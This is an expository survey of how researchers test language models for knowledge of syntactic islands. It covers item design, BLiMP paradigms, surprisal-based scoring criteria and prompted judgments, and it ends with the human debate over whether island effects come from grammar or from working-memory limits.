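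For subject clauses, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) compared "who the seniors defeated __ last week" with "who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial". The verb form and the words after the gap both differ. Using "it" in the good sentence, as Ross did in his examples about the teacher, keeps them the same. It also puts nine words between filler and gap in the good sentence and only five in the bad one, so distance can't explain why a model rejects the bad one.

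The original wh-clause items used "said whether", which is unusual in a positive statement, while "revealed" works naturally with both "that" and "whether". In the adjunct items, the permitted sentence included the description "the librarian in the dark blue glasses", which made it as long as its island counterpart but still left it one clause short. "Was sure that" supplies the missing clause.

### Left branches

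Ross's contrast between "How sane is Peter?" and "How is Peter sane?" doesn't fit the four-sentence design. The gap-only sentence has to be bad, but removing the degree word from "I know that Peter is very sane" leaves "I know that Peter is sane", which is fine because English doesn't require a degree word. The sentence with both filler and gap, "I know how Peter is sane", isn't clearly bad either, since "how" can mean "in what way".

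Wilcox and colleagues therefore compared two fillers, in 20 items of this kind:

- I know what color car you bought __ last week.
- \*I know what color you bought __ car last week.

"What color" can't be reinterpreted as "in what way", and a singular noun like "car" normally needs a word such as "a" before it, so something is visibly missing. But the comparison is looser than in the other sets because both the filler and the words after the gap change.

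The singular noun is important because "you bought cars" is a normal sequence, so a plural would make the bad sentence look good locally. But a model may assign low probability to "bought car" even if it hasn't learned anything about left branches. To check for this, we can add "I know that you bought car last week", which contains the same bad sequence and no filler. If the model has learned the constraint, "car" should be about as surprising after "what color" as after "that".

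### Verbs, embedding and the number of items

The test sentences use verbs that require an object so that the gap-only sentence has a clear gap. "The lion ate at sunrise" is a complete sentence, so "ate" would not leave a clear gap. Wilcox and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which verbs require an object. A stricter test writer could ask other speakers to rate the gap-only sentences.

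The test sentences start with "I know" because direct questions differ from statements in too many ways. "What did the lion devour?" differs from "The lion devoured a gazelle" in word order, the added "did" and the verb form. After "I know", changing one word can turn a statement into a question.

A gap has no surprisal, so the scorer has to measure the words after it. Those words must be the same in all four sentences, and readers must not mistake them for the missing object. "At sunrise" works, but "some mornings" might briefly look like the object of "devoured". When the gap is in subject position, the filler and the verb are adjacent, as in "who showed". Wilcox and colleagues considered this sequence too rare for a fair comparison, so they separated the two words with phrases such as "despite protocol" or "my brother said".

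Each island type had between 20 and 24 items. Much smaller sets give unstable results because one unusual verb can change the average. But adding more items doesn't help if they all repeat the same mistake.

### Hand-written items and templates

Writing items by hand is slow. The alternative is to use a template, a sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from word lists. Researchers have used both methods, sometimes together, for minimal-pair tests in many languages. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, has about ten hand-written pairs per construction. A Dutch benchmark combines ten hand-written pairs with 90 semi-automatically generated pairs that people then checked, and a Japanese benchmark takes its pairs from the linguistic literature.

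Templates can repeat a mistake thousands of times. In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir generated 8,064 four-sentence sets to test parasitic gaps, the gaps inside islands that a second gap makes acceptable. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, examined sentences like this one:

- I know who John's talking to __ is about to annoy __ soon.

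"John's talking" is intended to mean the talking that John does, which makes it a subject and therefore an island. But "John's" can also mean "John is", in which case the sentence no longer has the intended structure. This pattern occurred in 2,304 of the sets.

Pistotti and colleagues removed those sets and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft ten new ones around phrases like "the story about __". They checked the drafts by hand. In their tests, GPT-2 gave the continuation with a gap a higher probability than the one without, after a filler, in 5.6% of the original sets, 7.0% of those left after the removal and 60% of the new ones.

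The small rise after filtering suggests that the ambiguity explains little of the failure. The large rise on the new sets is hard to interpret because there are only ten of them, and in their model example the word competing with the gap is a name such as "Anna", where the original example has "you". Names are usually less predictable than "you", which alone makes the gap look better. A second measure compares the preference with and without a filler, so it largely cancels this difference. On that measure, GPT-2 improved only from 73% on the filtered sets to 80% on the new ones.

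Hand-written and generated items can lead to opposite conclusions. In 2018, Shammur Absar Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli generated sentences from patterns and concluded that networks react to complexity and word order, not to islands. Wilcox and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the patterns and partly to the measure Chowdhury and Zamparelli used, the probability of the final question mark.

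### The eight island paradigms of BLiMP

The best-known collection of generated pairs is *BLiMP* (2019), which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in a journal in 2020. It has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs that test one contrast. Linguists wrote the templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary annotated with grammatical features, such as whether a noun is animate or a verb takes an object. Eight paradigms concern islands. These pairs follow their patterns with new words:

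| Paradigm | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | Who did Anna annoy before calling Ben? | Who did Anna annoy Ben before calling? |
| Complex noun phrase | Who did the driver who hired Ben annoy? | Who did Ben annoy the driver who hired? |
| Coordination: object | What had Anna and Ben repaired? | What had Anna repaired and Ben? |
| Coordination: left branch | What hats had Anna bought and Ben sold? | What had Anna bought hats and Ben sold? |
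| Left branch: simple question | Whose coat did Anna borrow? | Whose did Anna borrow coat? |
| Left branch: echo question | Anna would borrow which coat? | Which would Anna borrow coat? |
| Subject clause | Who did Anna's hiring Ben annoy? | Who did Anna's hiring annoy Ben? |
| Wh-clause | What did Anna reveal she had repaired? | What did Anna reveal who had repaired? |

The sentences in each pair are equally long, and in all but the wh-clause paradigm they contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain the model's preference. But each pair gives only two of the eight sentences in a full set. In the adjunct pair, for instance, the bad sentence has its gap in an adjunct and also farther from the filler, so either difference could cause the preference. BLiMP acknowledges that a factorial design, which varies each of these properties separately, is the better test of islands.

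Several paradigms are also narrower or less direct than their names suggest. The complex noun phrases contain only relative clauses. The subject clauses are phrases like "Anna's hiring Ben" rather than the "that" clauses Ross discussed. The bad sentence in the second coordination paradigm violates both the coordination and left-branch constraints. The good sentence in the echo-question paradigm has no filler-gap dependency, because an echo question leaves the question word in place.

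About 20 people judged each of five pairs from every paradigm, and a majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of these pairs. This is reassuring, but the check covered only one pair in 200. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticised the templates for producing sentences that have implausible meanings and vary little in structure.

### When the bad sentence has the more probable word pairs

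Reordering the same words creates different pairs of neighbouring words, and some pairs are much more common than others. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP throughout training. In 24 of the 67 paradigms, the model favoured the bad sentences early on and never came to favour the good ones. Five of these 24 were island paradigms.

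Their explanation is that a model first learns which word tends to follow which. If these word pairs favour the bad sentences, the model settles on the wrong preference and has trouble unlearning it. They illustrate this with a pair that isn't about islands but also depends on a gap:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to __.
- \*Patrick is about to talk to __.

In a large corpus of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating". "To" is roughly three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", which slightly favors the good sentence. The other word pairs are identical. A model that used only word pairs would therefore give the bad sentence 649/3 ≈ 216 times the probability of the good one, an advantage of log₂ 216 ≈ 7.8 bits. To reverse this, a model's prediction at the end of the sentence has to reflect that "irritating" allows a gap after "talk to" and "about"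 doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to an island pair based on their notes:

- Who does Bob's attacking Claire irritate?
- \*Who does Bob's attacking irritate Claire?

The good sentence ends with "irritate", a verb that normally has an object after it. The bad one ends with a noun, as sentences often do, so the ending favours the bad sentence. But the bad sentence also contains the odd sequence "attacking irritate", which counts against it. Manna and colleagues judged by inspection which effect would be stronger, and had not yet built a word-pair model to check.

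Word pairs can also produce correct answers. In BLiMP's first coordination paradigm, the good sentences have a noun before "and", while the bad ones have a verb that still lacks its object, so a model can choose correctly without any knowledge of coordination. Manna and colleagues judge that word pairs predict their model's preference in six of the eight island paradigms. The model was wrong in four of those six and right in two. The other two paradigms showed little separation. A BLiMP island score, high or low, may therefore reveal little about a model's knowledge of islands, at least if the model is small.

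Some evidence suggests that larger models depend less on familiar combinations of words. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 paradigms with increasingly rare words. In the rarest version, 86% of the pairs of closely related content words, such as a verb and its object, never occurred together in a large corpus, compared with 9% in the original. Average accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. But the function words weren't changed, so cues such as a verb before "and" remained.

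The four-sentence design gives better protection, because the words around the gap are the same with "what" and with "that". A quick check is to run new items through a model that uses only the last few words, as Wilcox and colleagues did. If that model seems to obey an island on a set of items, the set needs rewriting. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for words like "anyone" and "ever", supports making this check routine. Across 14 models, whether a pair could be solved from short word sequences predicted the models' scores better than any other factor examined.

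### Writing items that no model has read

Linguists have repeated Ross's examples in textbooks and papers for decades, and all the BLiMP pairs can be downloaded from its repository, so large models were probably trained on many of these sentences. The effect is hard to predict when a test compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair. Training on both makes both more probable, which doesn't necessarily favour the grammatical one, and repeated quotation of a famous ungrammatical sentence could even make the model look worse than it is. But if the tester asks directly whether a sentence is grammatical, a model that remembers the sentence's asterisk or label can answer from memory.

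White and Arase's results show how difficult it is to detect whether models have memorized public test pairs. They compared the original BLiMP with their own version, which also uses common words. Six of seven models scored lower on the new pairs, with a median drop of 1.6 points. The drops were mostly in a few paradigms about islands and other gaps. Memorization of the public pairs could explain this, but so could the quality of the new pairs, because people found the new grammatical sentences less natural than the originals in the paradigms White and Arase checked.

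Fresh items should have new wording throughout, not just new names in a known example. A BLiMP paradigm repeats one pattern up to a thousand times, so a model trained on it may have learned the pattern as well as the sentences. Writers can search the web for their key phrases and keep the items offline until they have tested the model. Common words are better than rare ones. With White and Arase's rarest words, annotators couldn't decide on a third of the pairs in the paradigms where models' performance had also declined.

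A language model can help draft items, as it did for Pistotti and colleagues, but people should decide which ones to keep. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked three recent models to choose the better sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs. In 19 of the pairs, at most half of the human judges had agreed with the official label. The models caught 9% to 20% of such pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

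Those percentages are rough because they come from only 19 pairs, but a second result uses more data. Tang and Qu added 1,693 pairs in Quebec French and used a model to rate each sentence separately. Among the pairs that people supported, ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the model flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the average score by 5.6 points. A test writer who relied on this filter would discard good items because they are hard for language models.

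## Scoring: from word probabilities to a verdict

A set of eight test sentences yields eight surprisals, which the tester must use to decide whether the model has learned the island. Two researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they measure different words, or if one accepts a weakened link between filler and gap as evidence of learning and the other requires the link to be absent.

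### The licensing interaction

Wilcox and colleagues combined the surprisals of four sentences into one number, the licensing interaction:

$$\big(S[\text{filler, no gap}] - S[\text{no filler, no gap}]\big) - \big(S[\text{filler, gap}] - S[\text{no filler, gap}]\big)$$

The first half compares the two sentences that have an object to measure how much surprisal the filler adds. This difference should be positive in an ordinary position.

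The second half is the same comparison with the object missing. The result should be negative, because the filler now reduces surprisal. Subtracting a negative number adds its size, so both halves raise the score when the model has learned both patterns.

Here is an invented example, in bits:

| | Filler, no gap | No filler, no gap | Filler, gap | No filler, gap | Licensing interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
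| Ordinary position | 13 | 10 | 12 | 18 | (13 − 10) − (12 − 18) = 9 |
| Inside an island | 10.5 | 10 | 17 | 18 | (10.5 − 10) − (17 − 18) = 1.5 |

Each bit is a factor of two in probability. In the ordinary position, the filler makes the object 2³ = 8 times less probable and the words after a gap 2⁶ = 64 times more probable. Inside the island, these factors shrink to about 1.4 and 2.

Suppose these are averages over many items, and both the 7.5-bit drop and the remaining 1.5 bits are statistically significant. The model then passes if the test requires only a significant reduction, but fails if the interaction has to be zero.

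### What each criterion lets through

Wilcox and colleagues justified accepting a reduction by citing reading experiments as well as acceptability judgments. Readers' expectation of a gap weakened inside an island but didn't always disappear. For some islands, a model that never showed a link would clearly be too strict. For example, speakers accept some of the gaps in verb phrases joined by "and" that Boguraev and Mahowald studied.

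But the reduction criterion sets no minimum size for the reduction. With enough items, a fall in the interaction from 9 bits to 8 would be statistically significant, although the model would still link filler and gap almost as strongly as before. A model can also pass when only one half of the interaction has changed.

Requiring a zero interaction excludes both of these cases but admits a worse one. A model that never links fillers to gaps, such as the four-word baseline that Wilcox and colleagues tested, has a zero interaction everywhere, including inside islands. A zero interaction inside an island is therefore evidence of island sensitivity only if the same model shows a clearly positive interaction outside it.

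The two halves can also cancel. If a filler lowers surprisal by 2 bits whether or not there is a gap, the interaction is (−2) − (−2) = 0, yet the filler still affects both sentences. A stricter criterion requires each half to be zero. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its most stringent test. The table applies the three criteria to five invented models, assuming every difference is statistically significant. Each pair of numbers gives the first and second halves of the interaction.

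| Invented model | Ordinary position | Inside the island | Reduction | Zero interaction | Both halves zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link blocked completely | 3 and −6 | 0 and 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Weak link remains | 3 and −6 | 0.5 and −1 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Only the second half shrinks | 3 and −6 | 3 and −0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Halves cancel out | 3 and −6 | −2 and −2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
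| No link anywhere | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Benchmarks such as BLiMP use a simpler criterion: the good sentence of a minimal pair must be more probable than the bad one. A model can also meet this criterion without ever having linked a filler to a gap. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, one model that predicted each word from only the four before it gave the good sentence the higher probability in all 500 wh-island pairs, although the filler was usually further back than four words. It probably helped that many of the bad sentences had "whether" where the good ones had "that", a much more common word. The same model scored 55% on complex noun phrases, where chance is 50%, and another version of it scored 25%.

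The choice of criterion may even reverse a verdict. In the same work, small transformers (the design behind current language models) trained on 10 to 100 million words preferred the good sentence in 84% to 94% of the wh-island pairs. But a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, cited in that work, found that models trained on similar amounts of text failed on wh-islands and adjunct islands under stricter criteria. The models and sentences also differed, so the criterion may not explain the whole disagreement.

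Pair scores also depend on how the tester treats length. Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the two sentences of a pair can have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the good sentence has 8 tokens and a total surprisal of 40 bits, while the bad one has 10 tokens and 45 bits. The good sentence has the lower total, but the bad one has the lower average, 4.5 bits per token against 5. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ide and colleagues showing that the choice of scoring method can substantially change the judgments a model appears to make. Testers should choose a method before they see the results. Matching the number of tokens within each pair avoids the problem.

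### Which words to measure

Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal in two regions. The narrow region was the material just after the gap, or just after the object if there was no gap. For the wide region, they added up the surprisals from the position of the gap to the end of the embedded clause.

The narrow region works well for the second half of the interaction. After "I know that the lion devoured", the word "at" is the first sign that the object is missing, so most of the surprise falls there. In the 2018 results, the licensing interaction rose sharply just after the gap and then returned to nearly zero.

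The effect in the first half is spread over more words. "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" can still become grammatical if it continues "with __", so the filler may add a little surprisal at the object and a little more at each later point where no gap appears. The narrow region begins after the object, so it misses the first increase. Testers can avoid this by measuring surprisal at the object in the sentences without a gap. Each half of the formula then still compares identical words.

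The results sometimes depended on which region was measured. In the larger network, the wide region showed a stronger link for gaps in subject position than for gaps in object position, but the narrow region showed no difference. In the smaller network, the number of extra words between filler and gap had a tiny but significant effect in the narrow region and none in the wide one.

A wide region can also make a model with perfect knowledge of the island fail the strictest criterion, which requires both halves of the licensing interaction to be zero. If a model blocks every link into an island, "what" still has no gap to belong to when the model reaches the full stop, so the full stop is surprising. If this adds 4 bits, it adds them whether or not the island contains a gap. The interaction is 4 − 4 = 0, as it should be, but neither half is zero. Testers who use this criterion should therefore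 stop measuring before the end of the sentence.

### Deciding whether a difference is reliable

The eight sentences in an item share most of their words, so their surprisals tend to rise and fall together. An item with a rare verb may have high surprisal in all eight versions. Wilcox and colleagues handled this with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effects of the conditions while giving each item its own baseline. For a full set of eight, it can be written like this:

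$$S_{ic} = \beta_0 + \beta_F F_c + \beta_G G_c + \beta_I I_c + \dots + \beta_{FGI}\, F_c G_c I_c + u_i + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here *i* is the item, *c* is one of the eight conditions, *u* is the item's baseline, and *ε* is the remaining variation. *F*, *G* and *I* stand for filler, gap and island, and each is +½ when present and −½ when absent. The dots stand for the effects of each pair of factors. With this coding, the coefficient β_FGI is the reduction in the licensing interaction, which is 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 in the invented example.

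Statisticians call *u* a random effect because the regression treats the items as a sample from all the similar items someone could have written. A significant result then suggests that the difference would also appear in new sentences of that kind. As a simple check, testers can calculate the reduction for each item and test whether the average differs from zero. The individual values also show whether a few items produce the whole effect. Even in ordinary positions, about 14% of the individual licensing interactions in one set of the 2018 experiments were not positive.

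Sentences from one template don't count as independent items, so the analysis should include the template as a second random effect. This is useful only if there are several templates.

Running the same model again produces the same surprisals, so extra runs add no information. To draw conclusions about a type of model, researchers have to train several copies from different random starting values. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* used three such copies of each neural network. In one group of copies, accuracy on complex noun phrases had a standard deviation of almost 12 percentage points, even though the design and training text were the same.

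Finding no significant difference from zero does not show that the difference is zero, so an ordinary significance test cannot establish that a model meets the zero criteria. Suppose a small set of items gives a licensing interaction of 1.5 bits inside the island, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.5. The interval includes zero, so the model appears to pass. With many more items, the interval might narrow to between 1.2 and 1.8, and the same model would fail. To claim that the link is absent, a tester should decide in advance how small an interaction counts as negligible, perhaps half a bit, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

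### Asking the model for a judgment

All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which most commercial companies don't provide. Hu and Levy (2023) mention in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI withdrew access to many of the probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. The alternative is to ask a chat model which of two sentences is better, or whether a single sentence is acceptable, but Li and Kim point out that this also tests the separate ability to give judgments.

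Hu and Levy compared the two approaches in six models, using 735 pairs from BLiMP and another collection of syntactic tests. They measured the probabilities of the sentences directly and also asked for judgments in three wordings. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking. Models that could do the task at all gave better answers when they saw both sentences together. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong judgments don't prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge.

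Their models are now old, and larger ones give a different result. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Using probabilities worked better than asking the model when it had fewer than 70 billion parameters, but worse when it had 70 billion or more.

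Both methods were accurate, but they often gave different verdicts on individual pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues then tested whether models base their answers on their own probabilities. If they did, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start, but the answers showed no such advantage. Even a correct prompted judgment is therefore a poor substitute for a hidden probability.

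Asking a model to choose between sentences can work better than comparing their probabilities for some material. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis, such as "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". The largest version of Google's Gemma 4 chose correctly in up to 95.3% of cases when it saw both sentences, well above its score from probabilities. Pasternak suggests that the probabilities of such sentences are distorted because models rarely produce unexpected capitals or bold type. When random symbols replaced the usual marks of emphasis, scores from probabilities fell more than scores from choices between two sentences. Island tests use ordinary spelling, so this advantage may not carry over to them.

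Researchers also disagree about which method measures a model's knowledge of language. On one view, prompted answers draw on facts about language, while probabilities reflect the knowledge the model uses to produce sentences. Pasternak argues that the two may resemble comprehension and production, and that neither has to be the true measure. The first view is somewhat plausible for islands, because a chat model may remember the constraints from linguistics textbooks.

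However, a model can still choose wrongly when given the rule. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a short explanation of a grammatical rule, such as the restriction on left branches, and gave it to the model under test before that model chose between two sentences. On difficult island pairs from BLiMP, GPT-4o chose correctly 71.6% of the time after an explanation of an irrelevant construction and 81.6% after an explanation of the relevant one. GPT-3.5 stayed at 63%.

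Scheinberg and colleagues noticed that models often paraphrase both sentences before choosing, and that the paraphrases hide the grammatical difference. This mistake is likely with island sentences because their meaning is usually clear, as in Ross's question about the potatoes. Newer models make far fewer errors. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, GPT-5.4 chose the good sentence in at least 93% of pairs for each of the three island types. But we can't tell from these scores whether it applied a remembered rule, reacted to a surface cue or had internalised the restriction.

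### Bias and wording in prompted tests

Chat models have biases that affect their answers regardless of the sentence. When Scheinberg and colleagues showed models one sentence at a time, the models tended to answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" accepts every sentence, good or bad, so testers have to report accuracy on good and bad sentences separately or average the two figures, which gives this model 50%.

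Showing two sentences removes the bias towards "yes" but introduces a preference for the first or second position. A model that always answers "A" scores 100% if the good sentence always comes first. Randomizing the order lowers its score to about 50%, but that score doesn't show that the model is choosing by position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* therefore uses both orders for every pair and reports how often the model chooses the same sentence in both.

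If the answer probabilities are available, a tester can separate a model's preference for a position from its preference for a sentence. Suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.9 when A is the good sentence and 0.7 when A is the bad one. It chooses A both times, so a simple count gives one right answer and one wrong. Pasternak's method adds the logarithms of the probabilities across both orders, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The right answers give 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the wrong ones 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the model prefers the good sentence.

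The wording of the instruction to choose between sentences also matters. Pasternak tried two versions. In two of the Gemma 4 models, only the second version did significantly better than probabilities, while in a model from another family only the first did. A tester who had tried only one version could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

Some testers ask models for ratings instead. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked models to rate sentences from 1 to 5 and compared the answers with expected scores of 1 or 5. Ratings can show degrees of acceptability, but these expected scores don't include any intermediate values. The correct score can also be hard to determine. Johnsen lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but treats such sentences as generally good when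 discussing the results. Average ratings from people who judged the same sentences would be a better standard.

### What to report

For each island type, a report should give the average surprisal in all eight conditions, both halves of the licensing interaction with confidence intervals, and the words measured, so that readers can apply their own criterion. A sensible minimum for a pass is that both halves have the expected sign in the ordinary position and shrink significantly inside the island. The report should also give the share of the interaction that remains inside the island (1.5/9, or about 17%, in the invented example) and the score of a model limited to a few words of context on the same items.

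If only prompted judgments are available, the report should give the exact model version, every prompt wording, the accuracy for each order of the two sentences, and the share of pairs where the model chose the same sentence in both orders. It should present the result as the accuracy of the model's judgments, not as a claim about its probabilities.

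## Telling an island effect from processing difficulty

A licensing interaction that shrinks inside an island shows that the model links filler and gap less strongly there, but the island itself may not be the cause. Island sentences tend to be complicated, and the model might retain less information about the filler in any complicated sentence. Linguists have debated a similar explanation for island effects in people for more than thirty years, and much of that debate applies to models too.

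### Two costs and one memory

Robert Kluender developed the best-known processing account in the 1990s, partly with Marta Kutas. *Individual Cognitive Measures and Working Memory Accounts of Syntactic Island Phenomena* (Michel, 2014) explains that this account assumes people use a single limited pool of mental resources both to store words and to work out how the words fit together. When one task needs more, less remains for the other.

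A wh-island makes several demands on readers at once. They have to keep the filler in memory until they find its gap. They also have to carry it into a new clause, which takes more effort than carrying it equally far within one clause. Finally, they have to process the word that opens the clause, and "whether" or "who" takes more work than "that". Readers can manage each difficulty alone, but together they exceed what readers can handle, so the sentence seems bad to them.

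Kluender and Kutas tested this with questions like these:

- Has she forgotten that he dragged her to a movie?
- Has she forgotten who he dragged __ to a movie?
- What has she forgotten that he dragged her to __?
- \*What has she forgotten who he dragged __ to __?

People gave lower ratings to questions with "what" at the front, and also to questions with "who" in the middle. Questions with both received the lowest ratings, and the drop was larger than the two separate drops combined. Kluender concluded that linguists didn't need a special rule to exclude these questions.

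Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp gave some support to the idea of separate sources of processing difficulty. One response appeared shortly after readers met a filler and again around its gap. Another appeared at the first word of the embedded clause, and was smallest for "that", larger for "if" and largest for "who". Michel didn't find the second response in a later experiment, but thought the method was probably the reason.

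Michel also applied a newer theory of memory to islands. On this theory, readers store a filler without extra effort but have difficulty retrieving it at the gap, because similar words interfere. In a wh-island, "whether" is similar enough to "what" to interfere. The newer theory therefore predicts the greatest difficulty at the gap, while the older one predicts it at the start of the lower clause.

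### Richer fillers

If memory causes islands, a filler that is easier to remember should make them less severe, even when the structure stays the same. Hofmeister and Sag (2010), in *Cognitive Constraints and Island Effects*, tested this with sentences like these:

- I saw who Emma doubted the report that we had captured __.
- I saw which convict Emma doubted the report that we had captured __.

"Which convict" carries more information than "who", which should make it easier to retrieve from memory. People rated the sentence with "which convict" higher and read the words after "captured" faster. Ross's constraint can't explain this difference, because both sentences have their gap inside a complex noun phrase and it excludes them equally. Richer fillers also helped in wh-islands. In *Memory Retrieval Effects on Filler-Gap Processing*, Hofmeister (2007) had already found that richer fillers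 sped up reading in three constructions, and only at the point where readers had to retrieve the filler.

These results show that memory affects how people judge island sentences. They would show that memory causes the island effect only if "which convict" helped more inside the island than outside it. If it raised the ratings of ordinary long dependencies by the same amount, the gap between good and bad sentences would remain. The results for wh-islands are also weaker evidence than those for complex noun phrases, because many grammatical accounts already allow phrases like "which car" to move out of weak islands.

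### The factorial test with people

A low rating doesn't reveal its own cause, a difficulty that Hofmeister, Jaeger and colleagues, in *The source ambiguity problem*, made the subject of a whole article. A factorial experiment separates some of the causes by varying the length of the dependency and the structure of the sentence independently. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7:

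| | Clause with "that" | Clause with "whether" |
|---|---|---|
| Short dependency | Who __ thinks that Anna sold the boat? (6.5) | Who __ wonders whether Anna sold the boat? (6.0) |
| Long dependency | What does Ben think that Anna sold __? (5.5) | \*What does Ben wonder whether Anna sold __? (2.5) |

The top row shows that "wonders whether" costs half a point when nothing leaves the clause. The first column shows that a long dependency costs one point when there is no island. If these were the only costs, the last sentence would score 6.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 5.0, but it scores 2.5. The missing 2.5 points are the island effect, which researchers calculate as a difference of differences:

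$$DD = (5.5 - 2.5) - (6.5 - 6.0) = 2.5$$

A score of zero would mean that the two separate sources of difficulty explain the whole rating. In *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function*, Cartner, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an extended version of this design to study subject islands.

Michel points out two weaknesses of the score. First, the same score can come from different patterns of ratings, such as an unusually high rating for one of the good sentences, so researchers should also look at the four ratings. Second, people don't use rating scales evenly. In one of Michel's experiments, a single grammatical error reduced a sentence's rating to about 2.5 out of 7, but a second error of the same type lowered it only to 2. The island sentence has the lowest rating of the four, so the smaller drops near the bottom of the scale probably make island effects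 look smaller than they are.

More importantly, a positive score is consistent with both the grammatical and processing accounts. A rule of grammar could cause the extra 2.5-point drop, but so could limited memory that can handle either difficulty alone but not both together, as Kluender predicted.

### Memory scores and island effects

If island effects come from overloaded memory, people with more working memory capacity should show smaller effects. Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012) tested this prediction with more than 300 native English speakers in *A test of the relation between working memory capacity and syntactic island effects*. Participants rated sentences with wh-islands, complex noun phrase islands, subject islands and adjunct islands, some on a seven-point scale and some by magnitude estimation, in which people give each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence.

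The participants also took memory tests. In serial recall, they repeated longer and longer lists in order. In the *n*-back task, they watched a sequence of items and had to notice when an item matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. Sprouse and colleagues then checked how well the memory scores predicted each person's difference of differences.

Memory scores predicted island effects very poorly. Of the 12 main comparisons that Michel counts across the two experiments, three were statistically significant, and in those three the memory score accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation. Sprouse and colleagues concluded that islands probably come from grammar, but left open the possibility that the grammatical rules arose because they make sentences easier to learn or process. On that view, memory limits could explain why a language has an island without explaining why a speaker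 today rejects a particular sentence.

In *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments?*, Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012) objected that serial recall and the *n*-back task were poor tests of the relevant kind of memory. Kluender's theory concerns storing words while working out a sentence, and serial recall requires only storage. Sprouse and colleagues also hadn't shown that either test predicted judgments of sentences that are grammatical but hard to process. Without that check, the missing correlation between memory scores and island effects is hard to interpret.

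The two groups even disagreed about whether the relation was missing. Hofmeister and colleagues counted a significant relation for three of the four islands in the first experiment. Michel counted only one, leaving out separate analyses of people whose island effects were positive. Twelve tests at the 5% level should produce 0.6 significant results by chance on average, so three is more than expected, though the tests weren't independent.

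Even so, the relation is weak. Explaining 4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. The true correlation could be somewhat stronger, because measurement noise lowers the observed one, and each person's island score combines the errors of four average ratings. If half the variation in island scores and a fifth of the variation in memory scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.32 would appear as 0.32 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.2. But memory would still account for only about a tenth of the true variation in island scores.

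Sprouse and colleagues answered that other memory tests would probably have given similar results, and that the naturalness of their sentences had little to do with the debate. In their final reply, *Misapplying working-memory tests*, Hofmeister and colleagues pointed to sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which are grammatical but overload memory. In an experiment that Sprouse presented in 2009, people with lower memory scores rated such sentences higher. By the reasoning of the 2012 study, that result would mean these sentences are ungrammatical too.

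They also argued that memory tests predict judgments only within a certain range of difficulty. In their data, reading span, a common memory test, predicted ratings of moderately difficult sentences but not of extremely difficult ones. Differences in memory capacity don't affect ratings if a sentence overwhelms everybody.

Michel's own experiment answers some of these objections. Its 80 participants rated wh-islands and took four tests. One was reading span, in which people read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each, and it is the test most closely connected with the theory of memory that Kluender adopted. None of the tests supported a link between memory and the island effect. However, scores on one test, which measured how well people ignored words similar to those they had memorised, were related to the difficulty of a long dependency. The experiment could therefore detect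 at least some effects of memory, although the pattern wasn't the expected one.

Michel still didn't count the result as evidence against processing accounts, because greater capacity may mainly help with easier sentences. In an earlier study of brain responses, only people with good comprehension distinguished easy relative clauses from hard ones. The others responded to both in the way typical of hard sentences. Suppose a better memory raises the easy long question in the table from 5.5 to 6.0 and leaves the island sentence at 2.5. The island effect then grows from 2.5 to 3.0, whereas Sprouse and colleagues were looking for it to shrink.

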